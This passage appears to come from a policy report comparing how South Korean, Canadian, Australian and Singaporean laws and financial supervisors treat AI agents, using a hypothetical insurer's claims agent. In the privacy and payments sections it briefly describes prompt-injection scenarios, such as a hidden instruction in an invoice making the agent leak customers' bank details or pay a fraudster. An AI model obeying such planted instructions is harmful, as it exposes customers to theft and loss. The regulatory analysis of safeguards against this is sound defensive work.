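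These duties could apply to a company that builds agents on someone else's model. Eichen lists changes that may transfer responsibility, including fine-tuning that alters the system's risks, integrating the system with high-impact AI, and deploying it in a new setting that expands its use. A software vendor that builds a frontier model into an agent for a listed field should check whether the duties apply to it, even if it did no training itself.

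In January 2026 the government believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met the conditions. Park cites outside estimates, which he calls speculative, that GPT-4.5 was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations and Grok 4 with 5 × 10²⁶, both well above the threshold. If these estimates are roughly right, the government's view depended on the two conditions that involve judgement, which gives the ministry considerable discretion over whether the duties apply to anyone. Park also criticises the threshold for counting only training computation, when agents gain much of their ability from computation during use.

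A foreign operator without an address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily Korean users in the last three months of the year. A smaller operator must also appoint one if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order. The representative submits safety results to the ministry, requests rulings on high-impact status and helps the operator carry out its high-impact duties.

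### The insurer's agent under the Act

The Act has no separate category for agents, so a company must classify its agent under the general definitions. Suppose the hypothetical insurer is Korean.

An insurer that runs an AI agent behind its online claims form would first work out its own role under the statute. Its customers buy insurance, and on the ministry's reading it supplies them only with a result that AI helped to produce. The insurer is therefore probably a user, and the software vendor is the operator, with duties to protect the insurer. The answer would probably change if customers could put questions to the agent in the insurer's app, because the insurer would then be offering them a service that runs on AI.

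An agent that sorts the insurer's own invoices is more clearly outside the Act. The insurer is again a user, and even if a court called it an operator, the internal-business exemption would free it from giving notice. That exemption does not cover the high-impact duties, so an internal agent that helps decide whom to dismiss is less clearly outside the Act. Those duties apply to judgments that significantly affect individual rights, and Rhim advises employers to check whether their tools for evaluating and disciplining staff qualify as high-impact.

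If the insurer is an operator after all, it must next check whether the agent uses generative AI. The agent does, because it runs on a language model that produces text. The insurer could announce this on the claims page. It would also have to label any letters the agent writes to customers.

It is harder to say whether the claims agent is high-impact. The Act does not name insurance claims, but a decision on a claim affects a customer's right to payment, much as a loan decision affects access to credit. Park's summary of the guideline's categories includes certain loan reviews and fully automated hiring, but not insurance claims. The insurer's design also counts against high-impact status, because the agent decides alone only when it pays up to 500 dollars, and a claims handler reviews every rejection. If the handlers approve rejections without reading the files, the insurer loses its best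 argument. That argument would also be weaker if the agent could settle a 450-dollar claim for 200 dollars without review, since that is a partial rejection.

The compute threshold mainly concerns the American developer. The developer and the vendor would each need a domestic representative if it has no Korean office and exceeds one of the size limits.

The insurer may therefore have no duties under the Act, although it chose the agent's tools, set the payment limit and employs the reviewers. The neighbour with the damaged fence receives no notice or explanation because he is not a user. Both outcomes could change if a court adopted Park's reading of "operator", but most of the duties would still protect users rather than the neighbour.

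### Fines and the grace period

The ministry can investigate an operator, order it to correct a breach or suspend a service, and impose fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The fine applies to operators that fail to give advance notice, fail to appoint a required representative or disobey an order. The ministry can fine an operator for breaching the labelling or high-impact duties only after the operator ignores an order. The EU's maximum fine is 35 million euros.

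None of this is yet in normal use, because the Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period of at least a year. Published accounts disagree on what it suspends. Cooley, an American law firm, mentions only fines, while Shin & Kim and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* include investigations. The accounts differ because the ministry widened the grace period. On 12 November 2025 it promised at least one year "for administrative fines". By 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, the period also covered investigations, according to *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026), published that day, and a ministry release of the same date cited by Park.

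The later announcement makes clear that the grace period covers investigations as well as fines. The ministry said it would still investigate grave cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

It is less clear whether the pause covers corrective orders. Shin & Kim include them, whereas Eichen points out that the ministry keeps the power to issue them. Both can be right, because the ministry has promised to hold back without giving up any legal authority. The duties themselves have applied since January 2026, so an operator that gives no notice is breaking the law even if nobody investigates.

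The minimum one-year grace period ends on 22 January 2027. Officials said at the start that they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions. In July 2026, Lee still considered an extension an open question. She recommended against one and proposed a phased timetable with higher penalties.

### Criticism of the decree

Min, a privacy lawyer, argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the ministry used the decree to neutralise the Act. The September 2025 draft, which Min was writing about, added no fields to the high-impact list and set a compute threshold ten times the EU's. Only very large foreign companies would need a representative. The ministry wrote in its own documents that the planned pause in fines would have the same effect as a moratorium on regulation. Min concludes that real oversight of AI would have to come from South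 Korea's privacy law, which an active regulator enforces.

Most of this criticism still applies to the final decree, which kept the compute threshold and the size limits for representatives. The grace period has become broader since Min wrote. But Min overstated his objection that a company using AI need take no separate measures if the developer has met its obligations. In Eichen's account of the final rules, the company must build the developer's measures into its own procedures and add to them where its use creates new risks.

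The human rights commission objected to any delay in enforcement and warned that the unclear decree would leave loopholes. Civic groups add that the Act does little for people harmed by AI. If someone uses a chatbot to make a sexual image of a real person, the Act requires a label on the image, but the victim has to rely on other laws.

Companies, by contrast, complain that the Act is too broad. ITIF, an American technology policy institute, argued in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the Act's definitions are too broad and its regulatory triggers too blunt. It recommended that parliament limit the term "AI system" to systems that raise new governance problems. Small firms also face the same duties as large ones, though they usually have no legal department.

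The ministry says it is deliberately keeping regulation to the minimum necessary. It argues that the high-impact rules are for future risks, since few current systems qualify. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters in January 2026 that "the legislation didn't pass because it's perfect." He said parliament passed it because the country needed a starting point for further discussion.

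That is a reasonable defence of low fines and a slow start, since the government can raise fines and end a grace period, but a weaker defence of treating deployers as users. That decision leaves duties with vendors that cannot see how their customers use an agent, and waiting longer will not fix this. Park's example is that developers must monitor systems in operation and collect feedback, although they often have no contact with the people affected. An insurer that uses an agent can both monitor it and collect feedback from those people.

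### Amendments in 2026

The government's advisers share part of this criticism. In February 2026 the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy published an action plan that told the ministry to prepare amendments that would protect "affected persons" instead of users and divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. The council also wanted general-purpose models excluded from the high-impact category. Park, who served on the council, had earlier drafted a prototype for this part of the plan. According to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, the ministry planned to have a task force review the Act and its guidelines from February.

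Such changes could give the insurer duties of its own and bring the neighbour under the Act's protection. Park would instead remove from the Act most duties that arise during deployment and leave them to the laws for each sector, which in the insurer's case means financial regulation.

The amendments in force so far deal with other matters. Parliament passed them shortly before the Act took effect, and the last came into force on 21 July 2026. They require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and they support people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Six months after the Act took effect, companies were still asking for clearer criteria for high-impact AI.

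Members of parliament introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One, from Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party, would require operators to define an AI agent's permissions in advance and to manage the risks of security failures and malfunctions when the agent connects to outside systems. Another would classify AI as high-impact if it significantly influences how employers assign work and manage staff. A third would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. In early August, all nine were still either open for public comment or with the science committee.

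Kim Hyun's bill would require operators to define an agent's permissions, turning advice like Singapore's into a legal duty. Unless parliament or the ministry also changes the definition of an operator, this duty would fall on the vendor. The insurer could remain a user, even though it decides how much the agent may pay out.

### Japan, Taiwan and Brazil

Other general AI statutes differ in how much they require of companies. Japan's 2025 Act promotes AI research and use, and relies on government guidance and cooperation instead of penalties. Its principles, in the official version from Japanese Law Translation, include transparency in how people develop and use AI. Taiwan's legislature passed an AI basic act in December 2025 that sets out principles, leaves detailed rules on risk to the government and imposes no fines on companies. Brazil's pending bill is closer to the EU's law. The Senate's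 version would let people affected by high-risk AI ask for an explanation, contest a decision and request human review. These rights would help someone like the neighbour. When Park wrote in 2026, the Senate had approved the bill and the Chamber of Deputies was reviewing it.

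## Targeted laws in Canada, Australia and South Korea

A targeted law deals with one kind of harm or one use of AI, such as a chatbot's conversations with children or an automated loan decision. Canada turned to such laws after its general AI bill failed, and Australia prefers them to the mandatory guardrails it dropped. South Korea has its AI Basic Act and an older privacy law that its regulator enforces more actively. Most of these laws concern what AI systems communicate or how companies use personal data, so they apply to some of what agents do better than to the rest.

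### The case for closing particular gaps

Park objects that the harms of AI differ too much for the Korean Act's uniform duties, which is also the main argument for targeted laws. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, someone has to interrupt the conversation and find a person who can help, whereas a customer whose insurance claim an agent wrongly rejects needs reasons and a review of the claim. The drafters of a targeted law can name the conduct they want to stop.

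Existing law already covers some of the risks of AI, as Australia's Productivity Commission argued when it opposed the guardrails. Privacy law, for instance, applies to a firm's handling of bank details whether it uses an agent built on an American or Korean model or software without AI.

Supporters of targeted laws can also point to their penalties. Each of Canada's two pending bills allows administrative penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, far above the maximum under South Korea's AI Basic Act. Heavy fines may be easier to pass in a narrow bill, where companies can see what they would be fined for, but a general statute can also include them, as the EU's does.

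Canada's Bill C-34 is narrow but still vague. Sookman (2026), a Canadian technology lawyer, credits the government with avoiding the approach of its earlier AI bill and of the EU's law, but complains that the new bill, like the earlier one, leaves almost all the important details to later regulations.

### Canada after the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. The bill combined the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act with a new privacy law and a tribunal to enforce that law. According to the law firm WeirFoulds, the Act would have required risk assessments, measures against bias and public reporting for high-impact systems, and created offences specific to AI. Prorogation in January 2025 ended the whole bill, including the privacy reform.

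In June 2026 the government published a new AI strategy, *AI for All*, and introduced two bills. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, covers social media and chatbots, and Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June, covers privacy. Neither restores the lapsed Act's duties for high-impact systems. Parliament can now pass one bill without the other, although both depend on the same new regulator.

### Bill C-34 and chatbots

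Most of the publicity about Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, has concerned its ban on social media accounts for children under 16. It would also regulate chatbots as a category of their own. In the text that Sookman reproduces, a chatbot service is an AI system that meets five conditions:

- it communicates over the internet
- the public in Canada can reach it through a website or application
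- it responds to users in natural language, in a conversational and human-like way
- people can use it, over several interactions, to simulate a lasting human relationship such as friendship or therapy
- neither its developer nor its operator fully determines its responses in advance

The bill covers a service that meets the definition only if the service also has enough users or poses a significant risk of harm, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026). The government has not yet set the minimum number of users.

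The operator of a regulated chatbot would have to reduce the risk that it communicates seven kinds of harmful content, including material that sexually victimises children, incites violence or promotes terrorism. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, the service would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is immediately available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says this duty is almost certainly a response to the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia.

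The operator must also reduce the risk that the chatbot will pass itself off as human or as a licensed professional, manipulate users into an emotional attachment that may isolate them, or encourage self-harm or violence. Regulations could add to this list. Operators would have to design their services with children in mind and publish safety plans in which they assess the risks and report what they have done about them.

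A new Digital Safety Commission of three to five cabinet-appointed members would enforce these rules. It could hold hearings, order an operator to act and impose the penalties, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. For the most serious offences, a court could fine an operator up to C$20 million or 5 percent of worldwide revenue, though due care would be a defence. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says services would be treated equally wherever they are based, which matters because the large chatbot companies are American.

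The bill is not yet law. On 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. Enforcement would come later still. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), Geist, a law professor and critic of the bill, quotes a Conservative member of parliament who told the House that, on the government's estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to begin work. Geist also objects that the bill leaves open which AI systems it covers.

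### An agent that acts but hardly converses

Under this definition, the hypothetical insurer's claims agent is not a chatbot service. It communicates over the internet, serves the public through a website and produces text that nobody wrote in advance. But customers fill in a form and receive a payment or a letter. They do not converse with the agent and could hardly use it to simulate a friendship.

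If the insurer adds a chat window, the fourth condition becomes the difficult one, because it depends on what people could use the system for, not just on the insurer's purpose. A general-purpose model might well act as a friend to a lonely customer who came back every evening, unless the insurer had restricted it to questions about claims. The insurer might still not be covered if it has too few users. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* also notes that regulations can exclude systems that serve only specified purposes, and customer service would be an obvious candidate.

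An agent that works inside a company is more clearly outside the bill because it is not available to the public. An agent that corrects accounting records, for example, is outside the bill even if it could seriously damage those records.

The opposite case is a popular assistant that chats with its users and also operates their browsers. It is probably a chatbot service, so its operator would owe all the duties. But those duties mostly concern what the assistant communicates and how it treats the user. The bill's list does not include errors such as buying the wrong plane ticket or deleting a folder of photographs. The rule against posing as human may also not apply if the assistant emails a landlord on its user's behalf and lets him believe that a person wrote the message, because the rule is about misleading users and the landlord is not obviously a user.

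Regulations could close part of this gap by adding, for example, unauthorised purchases to the list of harmful behaviour. The addition would apply only to chatbot services, so a back-office agent could make the same purchase without breaching it. The bill's residual category for other online services would not help much either, because it covers services that pose a significant risk to children.

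The blogger arcanistzed finds a similar weakness with AI toys in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. A child talks to a plush animal without visiting a website, so the definition may miss a product that poses the risks the bill is meant to address. Both weaknesses arise because the drafters defined the service by its interface and did not mention an agent's tools or permissions.

Canada cannot count C-34 as regulation of agents in general. That is not a fault in the bill, because its drafters were concerned with conversations and content.

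### Australia's online safety codes

Australia already has binding rules on what AI services may produce. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, makes them enforceable by registering them. If a draft is inadequate, the Commissioner can write a standard instead. One such standard, in force since December 2024, covers some generative AI services and platforms that distribute models. It mainly targets child sexual abuse material and terrorist content.

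A later set of codes, which took effect on 9 March 2026, also covers AI companion chatbots. Services that could produce sexual material or content that encourages self-harm must keep such content from children, often by checking users' ages. A company that ignores a direction to comply with a code risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

These rules are in force, while Canada's are pending. Neither set covers an agent that settles a claim or changes a customer's address, because those actions produce none of the material the rules restrict.

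### Privacy law and automated decisions

Privacy law comes closer to what agents do because it deals with decisions. Bill C-36 would replace Canada's federal privacy law for companies, which dates from 2001. The bill defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, according to the law firm Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026). Because the definition includes "assists", a company would still have duties if the agent only made a recommendation. Under the Korean ministry's guidelines, by contrast, a competent human reviewer can take a system out of the high-impact category.

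The duties apply when a prediction, recommendation or decision about a person could have a legal or similarly significant effect. The company must publish a general account of its use of such systems. If the person asks, it must explain in plain language what kinds of personal information the system used, where the information came from and the main reasons for the result. It must also let the person write to an employee who can review the result. The person has no right to refuse an automated decision.

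A company risks the full administrative penalty for failing to publish the general account, but not for refusing to explain an individual decision. In the second case, the regulator would first have to order the company to comply, and knowingly disobeying that order would be an offence. These priorities are odd, because a rejected applicant has more use for an explanation of her own case than for a general account in a privacy policy.

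C-36 is further from becoming law than C-34. The Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) shows no second-reading debate before the summer break. The bill was still pending on 19 September, ahead of the autumn session, according to Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026). It is expected to take effect around 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

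Quebec has legislated without waiting for the federal government. Since September 2023, its privacy law has required companies to tell people when a decision about them is based exclusively on automated processing. People can ask for the reasons and present their case to a member of staff.

Australia's new duty is due to take effect on 10 December 2026, two years after the amending statute became law. It applies when a company arranges for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, if the program uses personal information and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The company's privacy policy must then describe the kinds of information and decisions involved, and distinguish decisions the program makes alone from those in which it plays a substantial part. The duty covers favourable as well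 as unfavourable decisions. Most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt from the entire Privacy Act.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has covered fully automated decisions since March 2024. If such a decision significantly affects a person's rights or duties, the person can ask for an explanation and in some cases refuse the decision. The right to refuse does not apply when the decision rests on the person's consent, a contract or a statute. The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the Act, published guidance on generative AI in August 2025. It discusses agents only briefly, in its advice on safeguards. The guidance creates no new duties, but the Commission can investigate and fine companies under the existing law.

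| Rule | Position on 6 December 2026 | Covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help | Explanation on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Bill C-36 | Pending | Yes | Yes |
| Quebec, private-sector privacy law | In force | No | Yes |
| Australia, automated-decision duty | Starts on 10 December | Yes, if the program's part is substantial and direct | No |
| South Korea, personal information law | In force | No | Yes |

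### The insurer's duties under privacy law

In Australia, the insurer would have to mention its agent in its privacy policy. The statute's examples of decisions that require disclosure include those affecting a person's rights under a contract, such as a home insurance policy. The insurer would list small payments among the decisions a program makes alone, and rejections among those in which it plays a substantial part. A customer whose claim was rejected would learn from the privacy policy that software was involved, but not why it proposed the rejection.

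Under C-36 she could ask for the reasons. In Quebec and South Korea, she probably could not do so under these provisions, because a claims handler reviews every rejection. That review protects her from the agent's mistakes, but it also takes her case outside the rule. The agent decides alone only on payments of up to 500 dollars, and few customers ask for an explanation of those. Insurance law may entitle her to reasons anyway. If the handlers only click "approve", she could also argue that the agent really made the decision, though she would need evidence from inside the company.

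Other parts of C-36 would affect the agent's design more directly. The insurer would remain accountable for personal information that its vendor and cloud company process on its behalf, and would have to secure equivalent protection from them, by contract or otherwise. Because the model runs abroad, the insurer would also have to assess the privacy risks before sending customers' data there. A hidden instruction in an invoice could lead the agent to send out other customers' bank details. If that created a real risk of significant harm, the insurer would have to notify those customers and the regulator. These duties would give the insurer a reason to restrict what the agent can read, which voluntary guidance only recommends.

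The neighbour with the damaged fence is somewhat better protected under C-36 than under the Korean AI Basic Act, because privacy law covers people whose information a company holds, whether or not they are customers. He could argue that the agent has made a decision about him if it uses his name and bank details to decide whether to pay him, but not if it only delays the policyholder's claim.

### Liability for what an agent says or does

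A company may also have to pay compensation for its agent's mistakes. The best-known decision on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the journey. Air Canada refused the refund.

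Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. It also found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, the tribunal held, since he had no reason to check one page of the site against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

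Moffatt did not have to prove which company in the chain had caused the error, which is an advantage for a customer who relies on a false statement. The insurer would be in Air Canada's position if its agent told a policyholder that a burst pipe was covered and she hired a plumber as a result.

The decision is narrow, however, and does not bind other courts or even the tribunal itself. Air Canada offered little evidence about how the chatbot worked or what the airline had done to make it accurate, so a company with good test records might fare better. The tribunal also did not have to decide what effect a prominent warning beside the chat window would have. Most importantly, the case concerned a false statement to a customer, not a payment to the wrong account. The neighbour also has no statement to rely on and no commercial relationship with the insurer.

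In an older case from Singapore, *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led automated trading programs to swap coins at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the trading firm that had profited sued. The Court of Appeal held that the contracts stood. The majority looked at what the firm's programmer had known and intended to decide whether the firm had knowingly exploited a mistake. It did so because the program only carried out his instructions and always gave the same output for the same input.

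That reasoning is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model. If the insurer's agent offered a customer ten times what her claim was worth and she accepted, nobody would have written the rule that produced the offer. A court could instead consider what the customer knew, or what authority the insurer had given the agent.

Penalties in public enforcement can be far larger than Moffatt's award. In 2022, Australia's Federal Court ordered the hotel comparison site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million for misleading consumers, partly through an algorithm that favoured hotels whose booking sites paid the company more. The consumer regulator brought the case under a general ban on misleading conduct, so it needed no new law on algorithms.

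### Harmful actions outside privacy and content law

Critics can object that targeted laws regulate speech and data, while the new risk from agents comes from their actions. Suppose a forged invoice tricks the insurer's agent into paying a fraudster 400 dollars, and this happens a hundred times. The agent has produced no harmful content and made no decision that hurts an identifiable customer, and it may not have disclosed any personal information. C-34 and the Australian codes do not apply, and the privacy laws offer little help.

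Defenders of targeted laws would reply that other laws already deal with the consequences. The fraudster has committed a crime. The insurer bears the loss and still owes money to customers with genuine claims, so it has a strong reason to fix the agent without being ordered to by a regulator. If it turns out that no existing law covers a particular kind of harm, parliament can pass another narrow bill.

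The reply is convincing when the deployer bears most of the harm from its agent's mistakes. It is much weaker when the harm falls on strangers, as it might if an agent adjusted a water utility's equipment or sent fraudulent requests to other companies' systems. Those people would have to sue after the damage was done, and they would face the problems of proof that the lawyers in Singapore described. Another narrow bill would also take time. The Canadian government introduced C-34 in June 2026, and the regulator may not be operating before 2028.

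None of the laws in this group requires a deployer to limit its agent's permissions, test it before release or stop it at a human checkpoint. Kim Hyun's proposed amendment to South Korea's general AI statute would require defined permissions. A targeted law could do the same for agents that move money or control equipment, without defining AI for the whole economy. Until a parliament passes one, the financial supervisor that licenses the insurer is the authority best placed to ask about the insurer's 500-dollar limit.

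## Financial supervisors' rules for AI agents

The financial supervisor that licensed the hypothetical insurer receives regular reports from it and can ask who set the agent's 500-dollar limit and why. In 2026 the supervisors of Singapore, Australia and Canada all told the firms they license how to manage the risks of AI, including agents. They can hold the insurer responsible for what an American developer's model does in its claims department, though they cannot order the developer to change the model. That responsibility gives the insurer a reason to demand more from its suppliers.

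### The case for sector supervision

A financial supervisor can ask an insurer for figures that show whether its claims handlers simply approve an AI agent's rejections, which a customer has no way to check. In late 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined how a group of large firms used AI. It then wrote to the whole industry with its observations and expectations (APRA, 2026). A regulator without a register of firms would have struggled to identify which firms to ask.

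Supervisors can also act without a new statute, because their rules on risk, security and outsourcing cover any technology. Routine inspections by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) are increasingly likely to cover how firms govern AI, according to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*.

The insurer is probably a user with no duties of its own under the Korean ministry's reading of the AI Basic Act. Financial supervisors, by contrast, start from the principle that a firm is as responsible for services it buys as for its own work. The law firm Blakes describes a report by two Canadian federal regulators that applies this principle to AI and holds institutions accountable for the results of third-party systems. If the insurer will have to answer for faults in a model it cannot inspect, it has good reason to ask its vendor about them before signing.

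### Singapore's guidelines on AI risk

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes agents. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS mainly expects institutions to establish clear accountability, manage risks throughout an AI system's life, manage the risks from third-party AI, and match their efforts to the level of risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions will be accountable even for AI that other companies develop, operate or provide.

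The Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) AI risk management guidelines are not yet in effect. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reported that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems, from 7 October 2027. They should meet Sections 5 and 6, on controls over the life of each AI system and the skills and technology a firm needs, by 7 October 2028.

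The consultation draft of November 2025 gives more detail on these headings. As Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* explains, a firm would find all its uses of AI and keep an inventory of them. It would then rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it, both before and after applying controls. The draft does not count software that only follows predefined rules as AI.

The insurer's agent would probably score in the middle for impact, since each automatic payment is small but there may be thousands. It would score higher for complexity, because it combines a language model with software from several suppliers, and for reliance, because nobody reviews the small payments.

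The rating affects how strict the controls should be. The draft's life cycle controls include independent review before release, testing, human oversight, monitoring, control over changes, management of third-party AI, and contingency plans for high-risk uses. If the final guidelines keep this classification, the insurer has until October 2028 to introduce the controls that matter most for its agent. That is a long time in this field, given that IMDA revised its own agent framework twice within five months. In 2027, MAS will ask the industry what further guidance on agents would be useful.

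MAS reported strong industry support for guidelines based on principles and proportionate to risk. ASIFMA (2026), an association of securities firms in Asia, told MAS that it strongly supported the aim of responsible adoption. This support suggests that firms find the guidelines workable, but firms also tend to like expectations they can interpret for themselves.

### The MindForge toolkit

In March 2026 MAS published an AI risk management toolkit for financial firms, written by a consortium of 24 institutions under MAS's Project MindForge. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026), the toolkit covers agents as well as older kinds of AI. Its main document is a handbook of 17 recommendations, each with practices that firms can adapt to their own use of AI.

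The project's participants included technology suppliers AWS, Google Cloud and Nvidia as well as banks such as DBS and HSBC, according to Fintech News Singapore. Suppliers know which requirements they can meet, but they also have an interest in keeping them modest.

According to the handbook, vendors tend to decline requests for details of training data, partly because the data is commercially sensitive, and most institutions have no documented process for deciding whether to insist. A vendor may also add AI to a product that had none, or change a model the institution already uses, under a contract that covers neither change. The handbook therefore offers a standard form, the AI Card, on which a vendor describes the model, its intended use, limitations, monitoring options and training data.

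### Checks on each action before it happens

On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Runtime is when software is operating, rather than being built or tested. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* explains that agents can act too fast and on too large a scale for people to intervene. SAFR therefore adds an automatic check between an agent's decision and its execution.

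Suppose the insurer's agent has processed a claim for spoiled food, and the next step is to pay the customer 180 dollars. Under SAFR it cannot call the payment system directly. It first produces a structured record of the payment it proposes, the reason and the supporting evidence. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that then handle the proposal:

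- Agent identity confirms that the proposal comes from an agent on the insurer's register.
- The controls repository, the insurer's rulebook, supplies the rules for this kind of payment. They may come from company policy, regulation, the terms of the product or the customer's own instructions.
- The disposition engine compares the proposal with those rules and selects one of four outcomes.
- The audit log records the decision. The system can only add entries to it, and any tampering leaves a trace.

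The insurer might configure the four outcomes like this:

| Outcome | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | Makes the payment | 180 dollars for spoiled food, to the account on file |
| Observe | Makes the payment but flags it for monitoring | 450 dollars to a customer with two other recent claims |
| Escalate | Waits for a person to decide | 2,300 dollars for a burst pipe |
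| Deny | Blocks the payment | Any amount to an account number that appears only on an invoice |

This is the kind of structural limit IMDA prefers, and it works only if the agent has no other route to the payment system. Like Terminal 3's payroll credential, it lets a false claim through if the amount is within the limits. Because the insurer writes its own rulebook, it could set the limit at 50,000 dollars and still have a working SAFR system.

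Firms have already applied SAFR to routine payments, reviews of wealth management documents and drafts of client material, according to MAS reports cited in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). More pilots should follow. Although SAFR is connected with MAS, Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not indicate what MAS will require in future.

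*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) raises a different problem: outsiders cannot inspect the limits that such software enforces. It proposes that a firm also produce a profile of each agent, stating what the agent may do and what evidence supports those limits. MAS can ask to see the insurer's rulebook, but customers and business partners have to take the agent's limits on trust, so the problem matters most for them.

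### The know-your-agent protocol

SAFR is for agents that an institution runs itself. Banks also have to deal with other people's agents, such as a personal assistant whose owner has told it to pay her electricity bill. On 19 November 2026 MAS said it would develop a Know Your Agent protocol for such dealings. The name recalls "know your customer", the identity checks banks carry out on new clients.

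The protocol should help institutions determine an agent's identity, authority and mandate (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). In the electricity example, the bank would need to know which agent is contacting it, whether the account holder appointed that agent, and whether she allowed it to pay any bill or only this one.

Chia Der Jiun, the head of MAS, said that many institutions had not yet set up terms or channels for agents. Without such a channel, the easiest option for a customer is to give the agent her own login details. The bank then cannot tell the agent from the customer, and the agent can do everything she can, including emptying the account if a web page contains hidden instructions to do so. She may also find it hard to prove that she did not approve a payment. A separate credential that she could restrict and cancel would avoid many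 of these problems.

The protocol is still only a plan. The insurer will need something similar if customers' agents start to file claims, because it must know whether an agent may only submit photographs or may also accept a settlement.

### APRA's letter and the standards behind it

APRA's letter of 30 April 2026 has no transition period. It mainly covers security, governance, suppliers and assurance, but briefly addresses agents' access to systems. APRA found that firms had not yet adapted their access controls to non-human users. It expects strong management of privileged access, meaning accounts with unusual powers, and specific controls over autonomous workflows. For the insurer, this suggests giving the agent a separate account that can make small payments but cannot change a policyholder's bank details.

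Firms should keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses, name an owner for each stage of a system's life, and involve people in high-risk decisions. Where AI supports a critical operation, they need a credible way to keep that operation running without the AI.

APRA also expects continuous monitoring, in proportion to how critical the use is. It considers occasional tests and samples poorly suited to models whose behaviour changes over time. If the insurer audits its agent each January and the developer updates the model in March, the updated model goes unaudited until the following January.

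APRA wants firms to map their whole supply chain, including fourth parties (the companies their suppliers depend on). Contracts should provide enough transparency and auditability for a firm to understand how a model behaves, how it has changed and how well it performs. Firms should also have realistic plans for replacing a critical AI provider.

APRA's prudential standards legally bind the firms it supervises, and the letter creates no new law. APRA does not name particular standards in the letter, but CPS 230 and CPS 234 are the most relevant. It warns that it will take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement action where appropriate, against firms that manage AI risks inadequately.

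CPS 230, in force since July 2025, deals with operational risk. An insurer must keep its critical operations, which normally include claims processing, going through disruptions. It must also manage the risks from suppliers those operations depend on, and its contracts with them must allow APRA to see relevant documents and visit their premises. CPS 234, in force since 2019, deals with information security, including the security of information that suppliers hold on a firm's behalf. A firm must tell APRA about a material security incident within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the agent leaked thousands of bank details, APRA could act under CPS 234 without having to decide what an AI agent is.

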